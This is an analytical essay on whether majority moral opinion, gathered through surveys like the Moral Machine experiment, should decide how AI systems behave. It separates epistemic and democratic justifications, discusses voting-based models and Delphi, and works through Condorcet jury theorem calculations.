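# Majority moral opinion as an authority over AI: the epistemic and the democratic case

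## Two reasons to let a majority decide how an AI behaves

Some AI systems have to act on questions that divide people morally. For example, when software ranks hospital patients for a scarce ventilator, some people would go by order of arrival and others by chance of recovery. One proposal is to survey the public and build the system to do what most respondents favour. A poll-based norm is a rule for an AI system's behaviour that someone adopts because most respondents favour it. Researchers and AI companies have taken steps towards this approach, and critics have replied that a popular moral opinion can still be mistaken or unjust. The dispute is about why the number of people who hold a moral opinion should matter to someone deciding whether to act on it.

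### The Moral Machine

Much of the discussion goes back to the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the MIT Media Lab and several other universities opened in June 2016. The team wanted to know how people think self-driving cars should behave when a fatal crash is unavoidable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported what visitors chose.

A visitor to the site saw two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each action killed one group of characters and spared another. In a dilemma that the paper reproduces, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on one of the two outcomes to answer the question "What should the self-driving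 car do?" The site offered no third answer, such as treating both groups alike, and critics have since asked how much this forced choice shaped the results. Every death was certain, and so was every character's age and occupation, a level of certainty that the researchers concede is technologically unrealistic.

Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random. The software drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two dilemmas for each of six attributes: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In each dilemma, it also randomly varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This random variation lets researchers estimate how much one attribute matters while averaging over the others.

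Visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions. In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues put the number of respondents at 2.3 million. A visitor could play as many sessions as she liked or leave in the middle of one, so the data set is not a vote in which each person counts once.

For each attribute, the researchers calculated the probability that a decision spared characters on one side of the comparison, minus the probability that it spared those on the other. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine values.

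| Comparison | Side that visitors spared more often | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| Number | More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Age | Young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Legality | Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 |
| Fitness | Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
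| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

In each age dilemma, people chose whether a younger group or an older one would live. A gap of 0.49 therefore means that about three-quarters of decisions spared the younger group, which is a large majority but some way from consensus.

Awad and colleagues identified the three largest gaps, for species, number and age, as possible building blocks for machine ethics. Among the 492,921 people who filled in an optional questionnaire, none of six personal characteristics (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) split respondents into groups with opposite preferences. Both men and women favoured sparing women, for instance, though women did so more strongly.

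Countries differed more. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine preferences were. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe; the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; and the Southern includes Latin America, France and some territories under French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strikingly strong preference for sparing women. Some of this variation was related to social conditions, with respondents in countries with greater income inequality tending to favour the higher-status character more.

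Someone has to specify which majority is meant before asking whether it should decide. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that respondents in the Eastern cluster cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young. A rule that cars should follow the three strongest preferences would therefore differ depending on whether the manufacturer consulted people worldwide or only those in the country where the car would drive.

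### From "most people say" to "the system should"

Suppose a manufacturer reads these results and programs its cars to protect the younger group, reasoning that the cars should spare the young because most people say they should. A person could accept that most people say this and still deny, without contradicting herself, that the cars should do it. The argument needs another premise to connect what most respondents say with how engineers should program the cars.

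The Moral Machine's results show why a majority preference is not enough to justify a rule. Participants preferred to spare the young, but the same method also found a preference for sparing executives over homeless people. If a majority were enough, cars should protect executives first. Almost nobody draws that conclusion, and the researchers reject it. They state in the supplement that they do not endorse valuing any humans above others and do not suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the site's classifications. Savulescu and colleagues argue that many people would probably also favour members of their own ethnic group, which the site did not test, and that a policymaker should ignore that preference however strong it was. Anyone who accepts the popular view on children but rejects the popular view on executives is relying on some reason besides popularity.

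Official rules can also conflict with the survey results. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving issued ethical rules for self-driving cars. One gives human life priority over animal life, in line with what visitors chose. Another forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which contradicts one of their strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who give children no special status must explain the decision and expect a backlash when a car first kills a child in such a situation. They predict how the public will react but do not conclude that the German rule is wrong.

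Responding to the experiment in The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, the philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) suggested imagining a human driver who defends her actions in an accident by saying that they matched other people's views. That match alone would not justify her actions, and they see no reason why it should justify a car's.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes a method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 for turning the survey responses into a formula that a machine can use. The method fits a weighted sum to each respondent's choices, with each feature of an outcome weighted by how much that person seems to care about it, and then averages the weights across all respondents. The averaged formula can score crashes that no respondent ever judged, which matters because there are far more possible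 crashes than survey responses. The Outline said the system aimed "to choose the same victim as the average Moral Machine voter". Averaging the responses doesn't make them more ethical, however. In a comment that Big Think repeated, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann observed that such a system is ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are.

### The epistemic ground and the democratic ground

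Two kinds of premise could connect the survey to the rule. The first, the epistemic one, is that a majority's moral opinion is likely to be correct, so a designer should follow it. The vote is then evidence of what is right, much as agreement among several doctors is evidence for a diagnosis. If three in four decisions spare the younger group, that is a sign that sparing the younger group is right.

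This defence presupposes a correctness standard, meaning whatever makes one answer to a moral question right regardless of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind the mathematical results that support majority judgement, of which Condorcet's jury theorem is the best known. Savulescu and colleagues make an epistemic case that does not rely on mathematics and is much weaker than the claim that the majority is right. They hold that a moral intuition gains some support when people in many cultures share it, provided nobody has traced it to prejudice or bias. They treat this support as defeasible, so later evidence of bias would cancel it.

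The second premise, the democratic one, is that a designer should follow public opinion whether or not it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* similarly distinguishes an epistemic perspective, which aims only at decisions that are good by an external standard, from a procedural one, which respects individuals' rights to take part. "The public wants it" can mean several things, and the democratic premise has three forms that rest on quite different facts.

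One reason is that people are entitled to an equal say in decisions that bind them. Everyone who walks along a street with self-driving cars bears some of the risk, so each of them should have an equal say in how the cars distribute it, whether or not they are good at ethics. Lazar and Klein doubt that a survey gives people that say, because they take democratic decision-making to involve debate and mutual justification as well as counting answers.

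A poll might also support a rule through consent, an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient who understands how a hospital's software ranks people for a ventilator might sign a form allowing the hospital to use it on her. A poll could support a rule in this way only if answering it amounted to giving such permission. Peter Singer made a related claim about voting in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973). According to Harrison's summary in *Democracy* (1998), Singer argued that taking part in a democratic procedure obliges participants to accept its results. Extending this claim from citizens at an election to visitors on a website would take further argument, and extending it to people who never visited would take more still.

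The last form is acceptance, the fact that people tolerate, buy or use a technology, whatever their reasons. If most drivers would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers, a manufacturer has a reason not to build one, whether drivers refuse out of principle or self-interest. Awad and colleagues appeal to acceptance when they write that ethicists' solutions would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and kept away from self-driving cars. *The Moral Psychology of AI* calls this the "Ethical Opt-Out". Acceptance differs from acceptability, which is whether a technology or rule deserves to be accepted for moral reasons. Acceptance is an odd form of the democratic case because it can give buyers more influence than bystanders. It still belongs there because, like the other forms, it gives weight to public opinion whether or not that opinion is right.

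A finding can look strong on one of these grounds and weak on another. If a philosopher proved that age should make no difference, the epistemic case for programming the preference for sparing the young into cars would fail. People would still have a claim to a fair say, and could still be expected to be angry when a car kills a child. If instead the preference were morally correct but the respondents were mostly young men with fast internet connections, the older people and non-users whom the survey missed could still complain that they had no part in the decision, and telling them that the answer was correct would not address that complaint.

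### Informing a decision and settling it

A poll that counts can also play a larger or smaller role. Authority is a result's standing to settle what the system should do, rather than just inform whoever decides. A survey only informs a regulator who weighs it against other considerations and then makes up her own mind, but it settles the matter if the car must do whatever the averaged formula picks.

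The creators of the Moral Machine mostly want majority opinion to inform policy, not decide it. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agree with their critics that policy experts, not a referendum, should regulate ethical trade-offs. They want the experts to know what citizens prefer, so that they can either accommodate the preference or prepare to explain why they have not. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Awad again argued that policymakers should not translate the Moral Machine's results directly into policy or give them to engineers to code into cars. One reason is that the sample consists of people who chose to visit the website.

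Both articles make an exception for cases where experts cannot agree, and let them use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. This exception is larger than it looks, because a tie-breaker settles the question. It gives the poll some authority, though only over options that the experts have already found defensible. Savulescu and colleagues take a similar position. They would use public attitudes as one input to a deliberation that also tests them against ethical theories, and would give those attitudes much more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. The philosopher John Harris, whom they quote, is far more hostile to polling. He calls the Moral Machine's work "useless" and the idea of deciding such matters by sampling preferences outrageous.

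Giving majority opinion authority over AI is harder to justify than consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy notes that a person can think democracy is better justified than its rivals and still deny that citizens have a duty to obey its decisions. Likewise, a manufacturer might do better to consult the public than to leave everything to its engineers, without being bound by the answer. But even consultation needs an epistemic or democratic justification. A regulator who reads a survey has to know whether it is evidence about what is right, a set of claims that people are entitled to make on her, or a forecast of what they will put up with.

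Anyone judging a poll-based norm should therefore first find out whether its proposers rely on the epistemic or the democratic ground. The epistemic ground depends on the respondents' reliability and independence, the record of past majorities and the wording of the questions, while the democratic ground depends on whether the poll gives people a fair say and whether acceptance or consent can justify the norm as its defenders claim. The next step is to examine the claims AI developers make for their own exercises in public input, and the last is to decide how much weight a poll may carry.

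## Identify which reason a proposal relies on

People who propose a poll-based norm do not always state which reason they rely on, and some switch reasons from one paragraph to the next. Two questions help a reader identify the reason. Suppose a hospital surveys city residents about how to allocate scarce ventilators. Seventy per cent would give them to the patients with the best chance of recovery rather than to those who arrived first, and the hospital programs its software accordingly. The mistake question is whether the result would still bind the hospital if its managers learned that the majority was morally mistaken. The source question is whether the poll would still bind them if a reliable source gave them the right answer without asking anyone.

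Nobody has such a source, but the questions don't require one. The reader can use them to set aside the poll's value as evidence and check whether there is any other reason to follow the poll.

A manager who relies on the epistemic reason answers no to both questions. She followed the majority because she took its opinion as evidence of the right answer, so she would drop the rule if she learned that the majority was wrong. If she had a reliable source, she would not need the survey, even if the two would have agreed.

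A manager who relies on the democratic ground answers yes to both. If residents are entitled to a fair say, they keep that entitlement even when they use it badly. A patient who has consented to a mistaken ranking has still consented. Acceptance is slightly more complicated, because residents who trusted the source might change their minds about what they would tolerate. But the manager would then be following their new reaction, and she would still have to find out what it was.

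The mistake question and the source question are different, though they can look the same when there are only two options, because learning that the majority is mistaken then also reveals the right answer. Someone might answer no to the first and yes to the second because she wants the rule to be both morally defensible and one that people had a say in. She would abandon a mistaken result but still thinks the hospital owed residents the chance to answer. The tie-breaker in Behavioral Scientist, which chooses only among options that experts can defend, could rest on a view like hers.

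Some people will reject the mistake question because they think moral questions have no right answers. They then can't rely on the epistemic reason, which assumes that a majority can be right, so any reason they have for giving its opinion authority must be democratic.

### Two earlier classifications

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, makes a similar distinction by comparing moral disagreements with two simpler kinds. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Their opinions are evidence about a fact, and anyone who already knows that the cinema is closed can ignore Alice's. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is wrong, so a planner should look for a fair or acceptable compromise.

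Emma and Fred disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. They may both want to keep travelling, but only if it is permissible, so their wants don't conflict as Carla and Dan's do. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious whether to treat their disagreement like the cinema case or the holiday case. An epistemic solution uses people's moral views as evidence, and a compromise solution uses them to find an outcome that is fair or that people can accept. Robinson also describes moral solutions, which apply a theory or principle, largely ignore who believes what, and need no poll.

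Compromise solutions may be meant to give people a fair say or to win their acceptance, and these aims can conflict. For example, a car that drivers are happy to buy may be unfair to pedestrians. Robinson reports that AI researchers currently favour compromise, probably in part because they treat moral disagreement as a clash of preferences. But a person can believe in moral truth and still want a compromise. She may be unsure whether a law requiring seatbelts is right but sure that a vote is the right way to decide. Her confidence in voting is itself a moral belief, and a survey about seatbelts is not evidence for it.

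People can disagree about that belief too, and Robinson accepts that designers have to start somewhere. Robinson advises choosing the procedure with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much would be lost as a result. Robinson concedes that this advice does not favour either kind of solution in general.

Baum, in a 2020 paper that Robinson quotes, lists three justifications for building an AI system on society's combined ethical views. One, the procedural justification, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which is the fair-say form of the democratic ground. Another, the "wise crowd" justification, is epistemic and holds that many people's views give better results than one person's. Baum objects that "better" then needs a standard from outside the crowd, because otherwise the crowd's views are good only by its own standard.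 Supporters of the procedural justification don't want designers to choose that outside standard.

The remaining justification, abstention, is that designers would rather not decide ethical questions themselves and so pass them to society. It doesn't answer the mistake question or the source question, because a designer's reluctance to decide gives no one else a reason to follow the poll. Baum also argues that abstaining is impossible, because someone must choose whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before any survey can begin. For example, an environmentalist may believe that people should drive slowly to save fuel but drive fast herself. A car that learned from her driving would drive fast, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would drive slowly, so the designer has to choose which measure to use.

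### When individual mistakes cancel out

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues make one of the clearest epistemic claims in the AI literature. They suggest describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, asking people which action is right, and training a system on the answers. Critics had worried that a system trained this way could at best match human morality. Conitzer and colleagues reply that it might do better than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". If one person gives loyalty too much weight and another too little, the average of the two may be closer to the truth than either.

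An answer can be mistaken only if there is a standard of correctness, so anyone who relies on this argument must answer no to both questions. The argument also covers only idiosyncratic mistakes, because averaging would not remove an error that most respondents share. Robinson also questions whether crowds are good at this kind of question. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote may produce a folk morality as inaccurate as folk physics.

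Elsewhere in the same paper, Conitzer and colleagues give other reasons. They write that a successful system need not "dictate one true answer" when people disagree, for example about whether it is wrong to lie to protect a relative. Its developers could adopt the values of one person or group, combine models of many people's values by vote, or keep only the values that everyone shares. None of these options requires the result to be correct. Conitzer and colleagues also hope that more people will accept AI decisions that take morally relevant factors into account, which is an appeal to acceptance.

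These passages need not contradict each other, since some moral questions may have a single right answer and others may not. But Conitzer and colleagues do not say which questions are which. A hospital manager who adopted their proposal and then found that her respondents shared a prejudice would not know whether to discount the vote. If the vote was evidence of the right answer, she should discount it. If it was a way of settling a dispute that has no right answer, the prejudice might not matter, or might matter only because it made the settlement unfair.

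### Voting when principles are missing

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the idea of voting models into the averaged formula for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They say that "ground-truth" ethical principles, which ethicists have argued about for centuries, have no formal specification, so they propose to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions instead.

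The system needs pairwise choices, which the researchers took from the Moral Machine: 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters. They described each outcome by 23 features, and each voter's model scores it with that voter's own weights, w. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the voter picks the higher-scoring outcome only with a certain probability. For outcomes x and z it is

P(x chosen over z) = Φ(w · x − w · z),

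where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 84 per cent. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most likely.

A car facing a new emergency would score each available outcome using weights averaged across all voters, then choose the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this only for dilemmas that engineering had failed to avoid and the law had failed to settle.

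They also proved that, once the averaging is done, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The outcome with the highest average score is a winner under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never makes an option do worse for gaining support. But the proof concerns the preferences that the averaged model generates, and the averaging itself can override a majority. Suppose two voters score outcome A one point above B, and a third scores B four points above A. B's average is two-thirds of a point higher, although two of the three voters prefer A. Such reversals seem to have been rare. In tests, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

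Those percentages measure how well the average reproduces the individual models, not whether the decisions are right or even whether the models capture what the voters think. Each voter made about 14 comparisons on average, from which the software had to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3 per cent of the time. The researchers could not run that check on the real data, because nobody knows how the actual voters would have judged the new cases.

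It is harder to say why a car should follow this vote. "In the absence of" ground truth could mean that moral questions have no correct answers or that nobody has yet written the answers down. Noothigattu and colleagues seem to mean the latter, since they want to add ethical and legal principles as these become available and fall back on the societal choice where the principles give no answer. That suggests the answer to the source question is no, because the vote gives way where a reliable principle exists. But the need for some decision in the meantime does not explain why it should be society's, since a coin toss would also always produce one.

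Noothigattu and colleagues hint at both reasons. They quote an earlier paper on fairness, which states that without ground truth one must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". Approximating the truth is an epistemic aim, while in the democratic case agreement matters even when it is mistaken. They also hope that the system could give ethicists preliminary guidance, which makes sense only if the votes are evidence. Robinson nevertheless classifies their system as a compromise, which fits how it works, since it gives every voter's model equal weight and never estimates how likely any voter is to be right.

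### Predicting opinion without endorsing it

Some researchers explicitly do not rely on the epistemic case. In 2021 a team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that answers descriptions of everyday situations with moral judgements such as "it's wrong". As Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the team trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time on situations outside its training data. The team released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them as correct, and says it designed Delphi to predict moral judgements rather than to prescribe a "moral truth".

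*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) replied to the first version of the original Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), that nobody can build such a system and remain neutral. A survey researcher reports what people think, but building a machine that labels any situation right or wrong means telling its users how things ought to be. In a later revision, the Delphi team answer that they are doing descriptive ethics, which states that people think abandoning babies is bad, rather than prescriptive ethics, which states that abandoning babies is bad. The distinction is sound, but Delphi's answers take the prescriptive form because they leave out the words "people think".

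The uses that Jiang and colleagues report also support the critics. In one experiment, a program wrote stories, and Delphi picked the most morally positive of its candidate sentences. The crowd's predicted opinion therefore determined which sentences went into the stories. This gave that opinion a little authority, whatever the team say about endorsing it.

The team do not treat the crowd's judgements as final either. They tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that people of various identities have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted every output that contradicted a statement as bias. Delphi's outputs contradicted 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. The team then added training data on social justice, which reduced the figure to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers judged the new examples too, but the team chose those examples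 to correct a fault they had identified by a standard outside the original data. On human rights, at least, their answer to the mistake question is no. They justify the overall approach by citing the political philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed finding patterns in people's moral judgements and later argued that principles of justice should correct those patterns.

Talat and colleagues attack both grounds. Against the epistemic one, they cite the statistician Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was very close. They call it a "category error" to treat morality the same way, because an ox's weight has a single answer that anyone can verify. They evidently think that a majority can be morally wrong, since they condemn discrimination against Roma people in places where most of the population supports it. Their objection is therefore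 stronger if it is about whether moral answers can be checked, rather than whether correct ones exist. Galton could compare the average guess with the ox's measured weight, but nobody can check a moral opinion that way. This does not refute the claim that individual mistakes cancel out, but it removes the obvious way to test it.

They object to the democratic ground by describing a system like Delphi as "populism without democracy". It appeals to what most people think, yet gives those people no part in the decision and no chance to contest it. The crowdworkers supplied judgements for a data set but had no control over the resulting model's output. This is a serious objection to any claim that Delphi gives people a fair say, but Jiang and colleagues hardly make that claim. They say they start from ordinary people's judgements to reduce the role of the researchers' own values, which is close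 to Baum's abstention.

### How a proposal slides between grounds

The table sets out what each proposal offers in support of its poll.

| Proposal | Epistemic ground | Democratic ground | Role of public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and colleagues | States it: individual mistakes may cancel out | Implies it: people's values may vote, and more people may accept the result | Could settle the system's choices |
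| Noothigattu and colleagues | Implies it: society's view approximates missing principles | Implies it: every voter's model counts equally | Settles what engineering and law leave open |
| Behavioral Scientist essay | Disclaims the view that what is popular is always right | States acceptance and implies fair say | Informs experts and may break ties |
| Jiang and colleagues | Disclaims it | Barely implies it: learns from ordinary people, not moral authorities | Something to predict, though it settles outputs in some uses |

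The Behavioral Scientist essay, by members of the Moral Machine team, shows that even a modest proposal can be unclear about which reason it relies on. They say that experts should anticipate how the public will react, which is about acceptance, and they hope to "democratize" the regulation of AI, which sounds like giving people a fair say. Their proposal to use public opinion as a tie-breaker could also rest on more than one reason. In their example, the German commission on automated driving recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Experts could ask the public to break this tie because the right answer is hard to discern, which treats opinion as evidence, or because people should choose between two reasonable policies, which gives them a say.

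Shifts of this kind often happen because a single word has two meanings. "Accuracy" usually means getting things right, but in the Delphi and Moral Machine experiments it means matching a set of opinions or models. A reader who forgets this may take a score above 90 per cent as evidence of good moral judgement. "Acceptable" can mean either that people accept something or that it deserves to be accepted. A reader can catch these shifts by asking the mistake question about each passage separately. If the answer changes between passages, the proposal has switched to a different reason.

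A proposal may openly rely on both the epistemic and the democratic case, and together they can support it more strongly than either would alone. Its defenders then have to meet the conditions for both, and a single survey may not be enough to do that.

### What turns on the answer

The hospital's reason for asking people determines whom it should ask. If it wants the right answer, it should ask whoever judges such questions best, even if they live in another city and will never need its ventilators. If it wants to give people a fair say, it must ask those the rule will bind, including those who judge poorly. If it wants consent, it must get it from each patient. If it wants acceptance, it should ask those whose refusal would cause trouble, such as staff who might not use the software.

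The reason also determines how to combine the answers. If the aim is to give people a fair say, the hospital should count everyone equally. If the reason is epistemic, it may give more weight to better judges, and it may even have reason to act against a majority it thinks is probably right. Robinson describes a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that weighs how bad each possible error would be by how likely it is. To use invented numbers, suppose the hospital reads its survey as a 70 per cent chance that ranking by recovery is right and a 30 per cent chance that ranking by arrival is right. Wrongly ranking by arrival would be a moral loss of 10, and wrongly ranking by recovery a loss of 30. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 for ranking by arrival and 0.3 × 30 = 9 for ranking by recovery, so under this rule the hospital should rank by arrival, as the minority favours.

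Finally, the reason a proposal relies on determines what would defeat it. Evidence that respondents shared a bias undermines an epistemic defence of a poll, as does a better source of moral knowledge. Someone who defends the poll because it gives people a fair say can admit the bias and still hold that the result is binding, but she faces a serious objection if the survey left out people whom the rule affects. An unrepresentative sample damages the epistemic defence only if it made the answer less likely to be right. An appeal to consent fails if nobody gave permission, and a prediction that drivers will reject a car fails if they buy it.

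## Calculate what a majority verdict would show if the conditions held

The epistemic case depends on a link between how many people hold a moral opinion and how likely that opinion is to be right. The best-known link is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The theorem gives exact figures, so a reader can calculate how strong a poll's evidence would be if its respondents met the theorem's conditions.

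In its modern form, the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the respondents say. Each respondent has the same competence, p, the probability of answering correctly. Their answers are independent, so whether one respondent is right doesn't change the probability that another is. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) points out that respondents must also answer sincerely rather than tactically. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single respondent, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

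In the hospital's survey, suppose there is a correct answer to whether the software should rank patients by chance of recovery or by order of arrival.

### From three respondents to a thousand

Say the hospital asks three people, each with a competence of 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. The probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The probability that the first two are right and the third is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and this counts three times because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The total is 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648, slightly better than one person alone. Siscoe works through the same case in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* and finds that a majority of 25 such people would be right with probability 0.846.

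Multiplying the probabilities is valid only because the answers are independent. If the second and third respondents always copied the first, the majority would be right 60 per cent of the time, no matter how many more copiers the hospital surveyed.

For any odd number of respondents, n, the general formula is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

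Here k is the number of respondents who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. The formula gives these results:

| Competence | 1 respondent | 101 respondents | 1,001 respondents | 10,001 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
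| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |

The top row rises because of the law of large numbers, which also makes the share of heads settle near one half over many tosses of a fair coin. Among many respondents with a competence of 0.55, about 55 per cent will be right. With 101 respondents, the share who are right typically differs from 55 per cent by about five percentage points, so the majority is wrong roughly one time in six. With 1,001, the typical difference is only 1.6 points, and a correct majority becomes almost certain.

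In the bottom rows, p is below one half. Each respondent is then more likely to be wrong than right, so by the same law the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the sample grows, until it is almost certain to be wrong. Schamberger reports that List and Pettit call this the "reverse Condorcet jury theorem". A p of 0.51 differs from a p of 0.49 by only two correct answers in every hundred, yet with 10,001 respondents the majority is almost certainly right at 0.51 and almost certainly wrong at 0.49. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore needs good evidence that p exceeds one half on the moral question at hand.

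### What a particular split would prove

The table gives the probability that a majority will be right before anyone has answered. But the hospital's manager already has the results and wants to know how likely the majority's answer is to be correct. List (2004) shows how to calculate this in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

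Suppose 520 of 1,000 respondents favour recovery and 480 favour arrival, and the manager knows that p is 0.55. A respondent answers "recovery" with probability 0.55 if recovery is correct and 0.45 if arrival is correct, so each such answer multiplies the odds in favour of recovery by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each answer of "arrival" divides the odds by the same factor, so the 480 answers for arrival cancel 480 of those for recovery. The remaining 40 answers multiply the odds by 1.22 forty times. If the manager thought the two answers equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 3,000 to 1 that recovery is correct.

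This calculation depends only on the margin of 40, not on the sample size or the percentage, so a vote of 520 to 480 is exactly as strong as a vote of 40 to 0. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

The manager's starting opinion also matters. If she had read the arguments and concluded that recovery had only one chance in a thousand of being correct, the four-point lead in the same poll would still raise that to about 75 per cent.

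This calculation assumes that respondents are equally good at recognising either answer when it is correct, which List calls symmetrical competence. Many surveys ask whether people approve of a rule, and respondents may lean towards yes. Suppose each respondent has a 65 per cent chance of approving of the rule if it is right and a 49 per cent chance if it is wrong. Each is then more likely than not to be correct in either case. But if 520 out of 1,000 approve, their majority would be evidence against the rule, because 520 is much closer to the 490 approvals expected for a wrong rule than to the 650 expected for a right one.

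### Whether anyone believes the odds

The Moral Machine is a good test of how far people would trust this calculation. Its gap of 0.12 in favour of sparing women means that about 56 per cent of decisions spared the women. If 1,000 independent respondents with a competence of 0.55 had split 560 to 440, the margin would be 120, and the odds that cars should save women before men would be nearly 29 billion to 1. Such a split would not be unusual, since we would expect about 550 correct answers from this group. Yet I know of no proponent of poll-based norms who claims to be anywhere near that certain.

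The Moral Machine team do not accept the majority's verdict, since they refuse to endorse valuing any humans above others. The arithmetic is correct, so if the odds it gives are absurd, at least one premise must be false. Perhaps the question has no correct answer, respondents are not reliably better than chance, or their answers are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that jury theorems which make huge groups infallible might be seen as "arguments against their own premises".

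A defender could reply that the problem comes from assuming a known value of p. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson, 2009) assumes only that p lies between one half and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The vote is then evidence about competence as well as about the answer, because a close result suggests that the question is hard. Under its model, ten jurors who all agree are right with a probability of 0.9995, while a jury of 100 that splits 56 to 44 is right with a probability of 0.88, even though its margin is 12 votes rather than 10.

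Applied to the hospital's 520 to 480 split, their formula gives odds of roughly 9 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1, which a sensible person might accept. But the 560 to 440 split in favour of sparing women still gives odds of more than 10,000 to 1. In this model, admitting ignorance about p makes close results much less conclusive but leaves clear majorities almost as conclusive as before, because the model still includes the assumption that p is above one half.

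Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, drop that assumption and infer the voters' competence from the result. If 60 per cent of a large group choose one answer, and the theorem's other conditions hold, then competence must be either about 0.6, in which case the majority is right, or about 0.4, in which case it is wrong. We cannot tell which from the count alone, since both would produce the same split.

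This severely limits what a large poll can add. Suppose the manager thinks the two answers equally likely and is 80 per cent confident that her respondents' competence is 0.6 rather than 0.4. After a 600 to 400 vote, she should be 80 per cent confident that the majority is right. She has learned which answer the majority favours, but her confidence in that answer is no higher than the confidence she already had in her respondents.

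Goodin and Estlund suggest that larger majorities may still be more persuasive to someone who is inclined to trust other people's judgement. It is easy to believe that people are right 49.9 per cent of the time on a difficult subject, but harder to believe they are right only 30 per cent of the time. A 70 to 30 split would therefore be stronger evidence for the majority's view than a very close one. On moral questions, though, the lower figure is sometimes more believable. About two-thirds of the Moral Machine's decisions on social status spared the higher-status character. Anyone who thinks that was the wrong choice, and accepts the theorem's other conditions, must conclude that respondents were right only about a third of the time.

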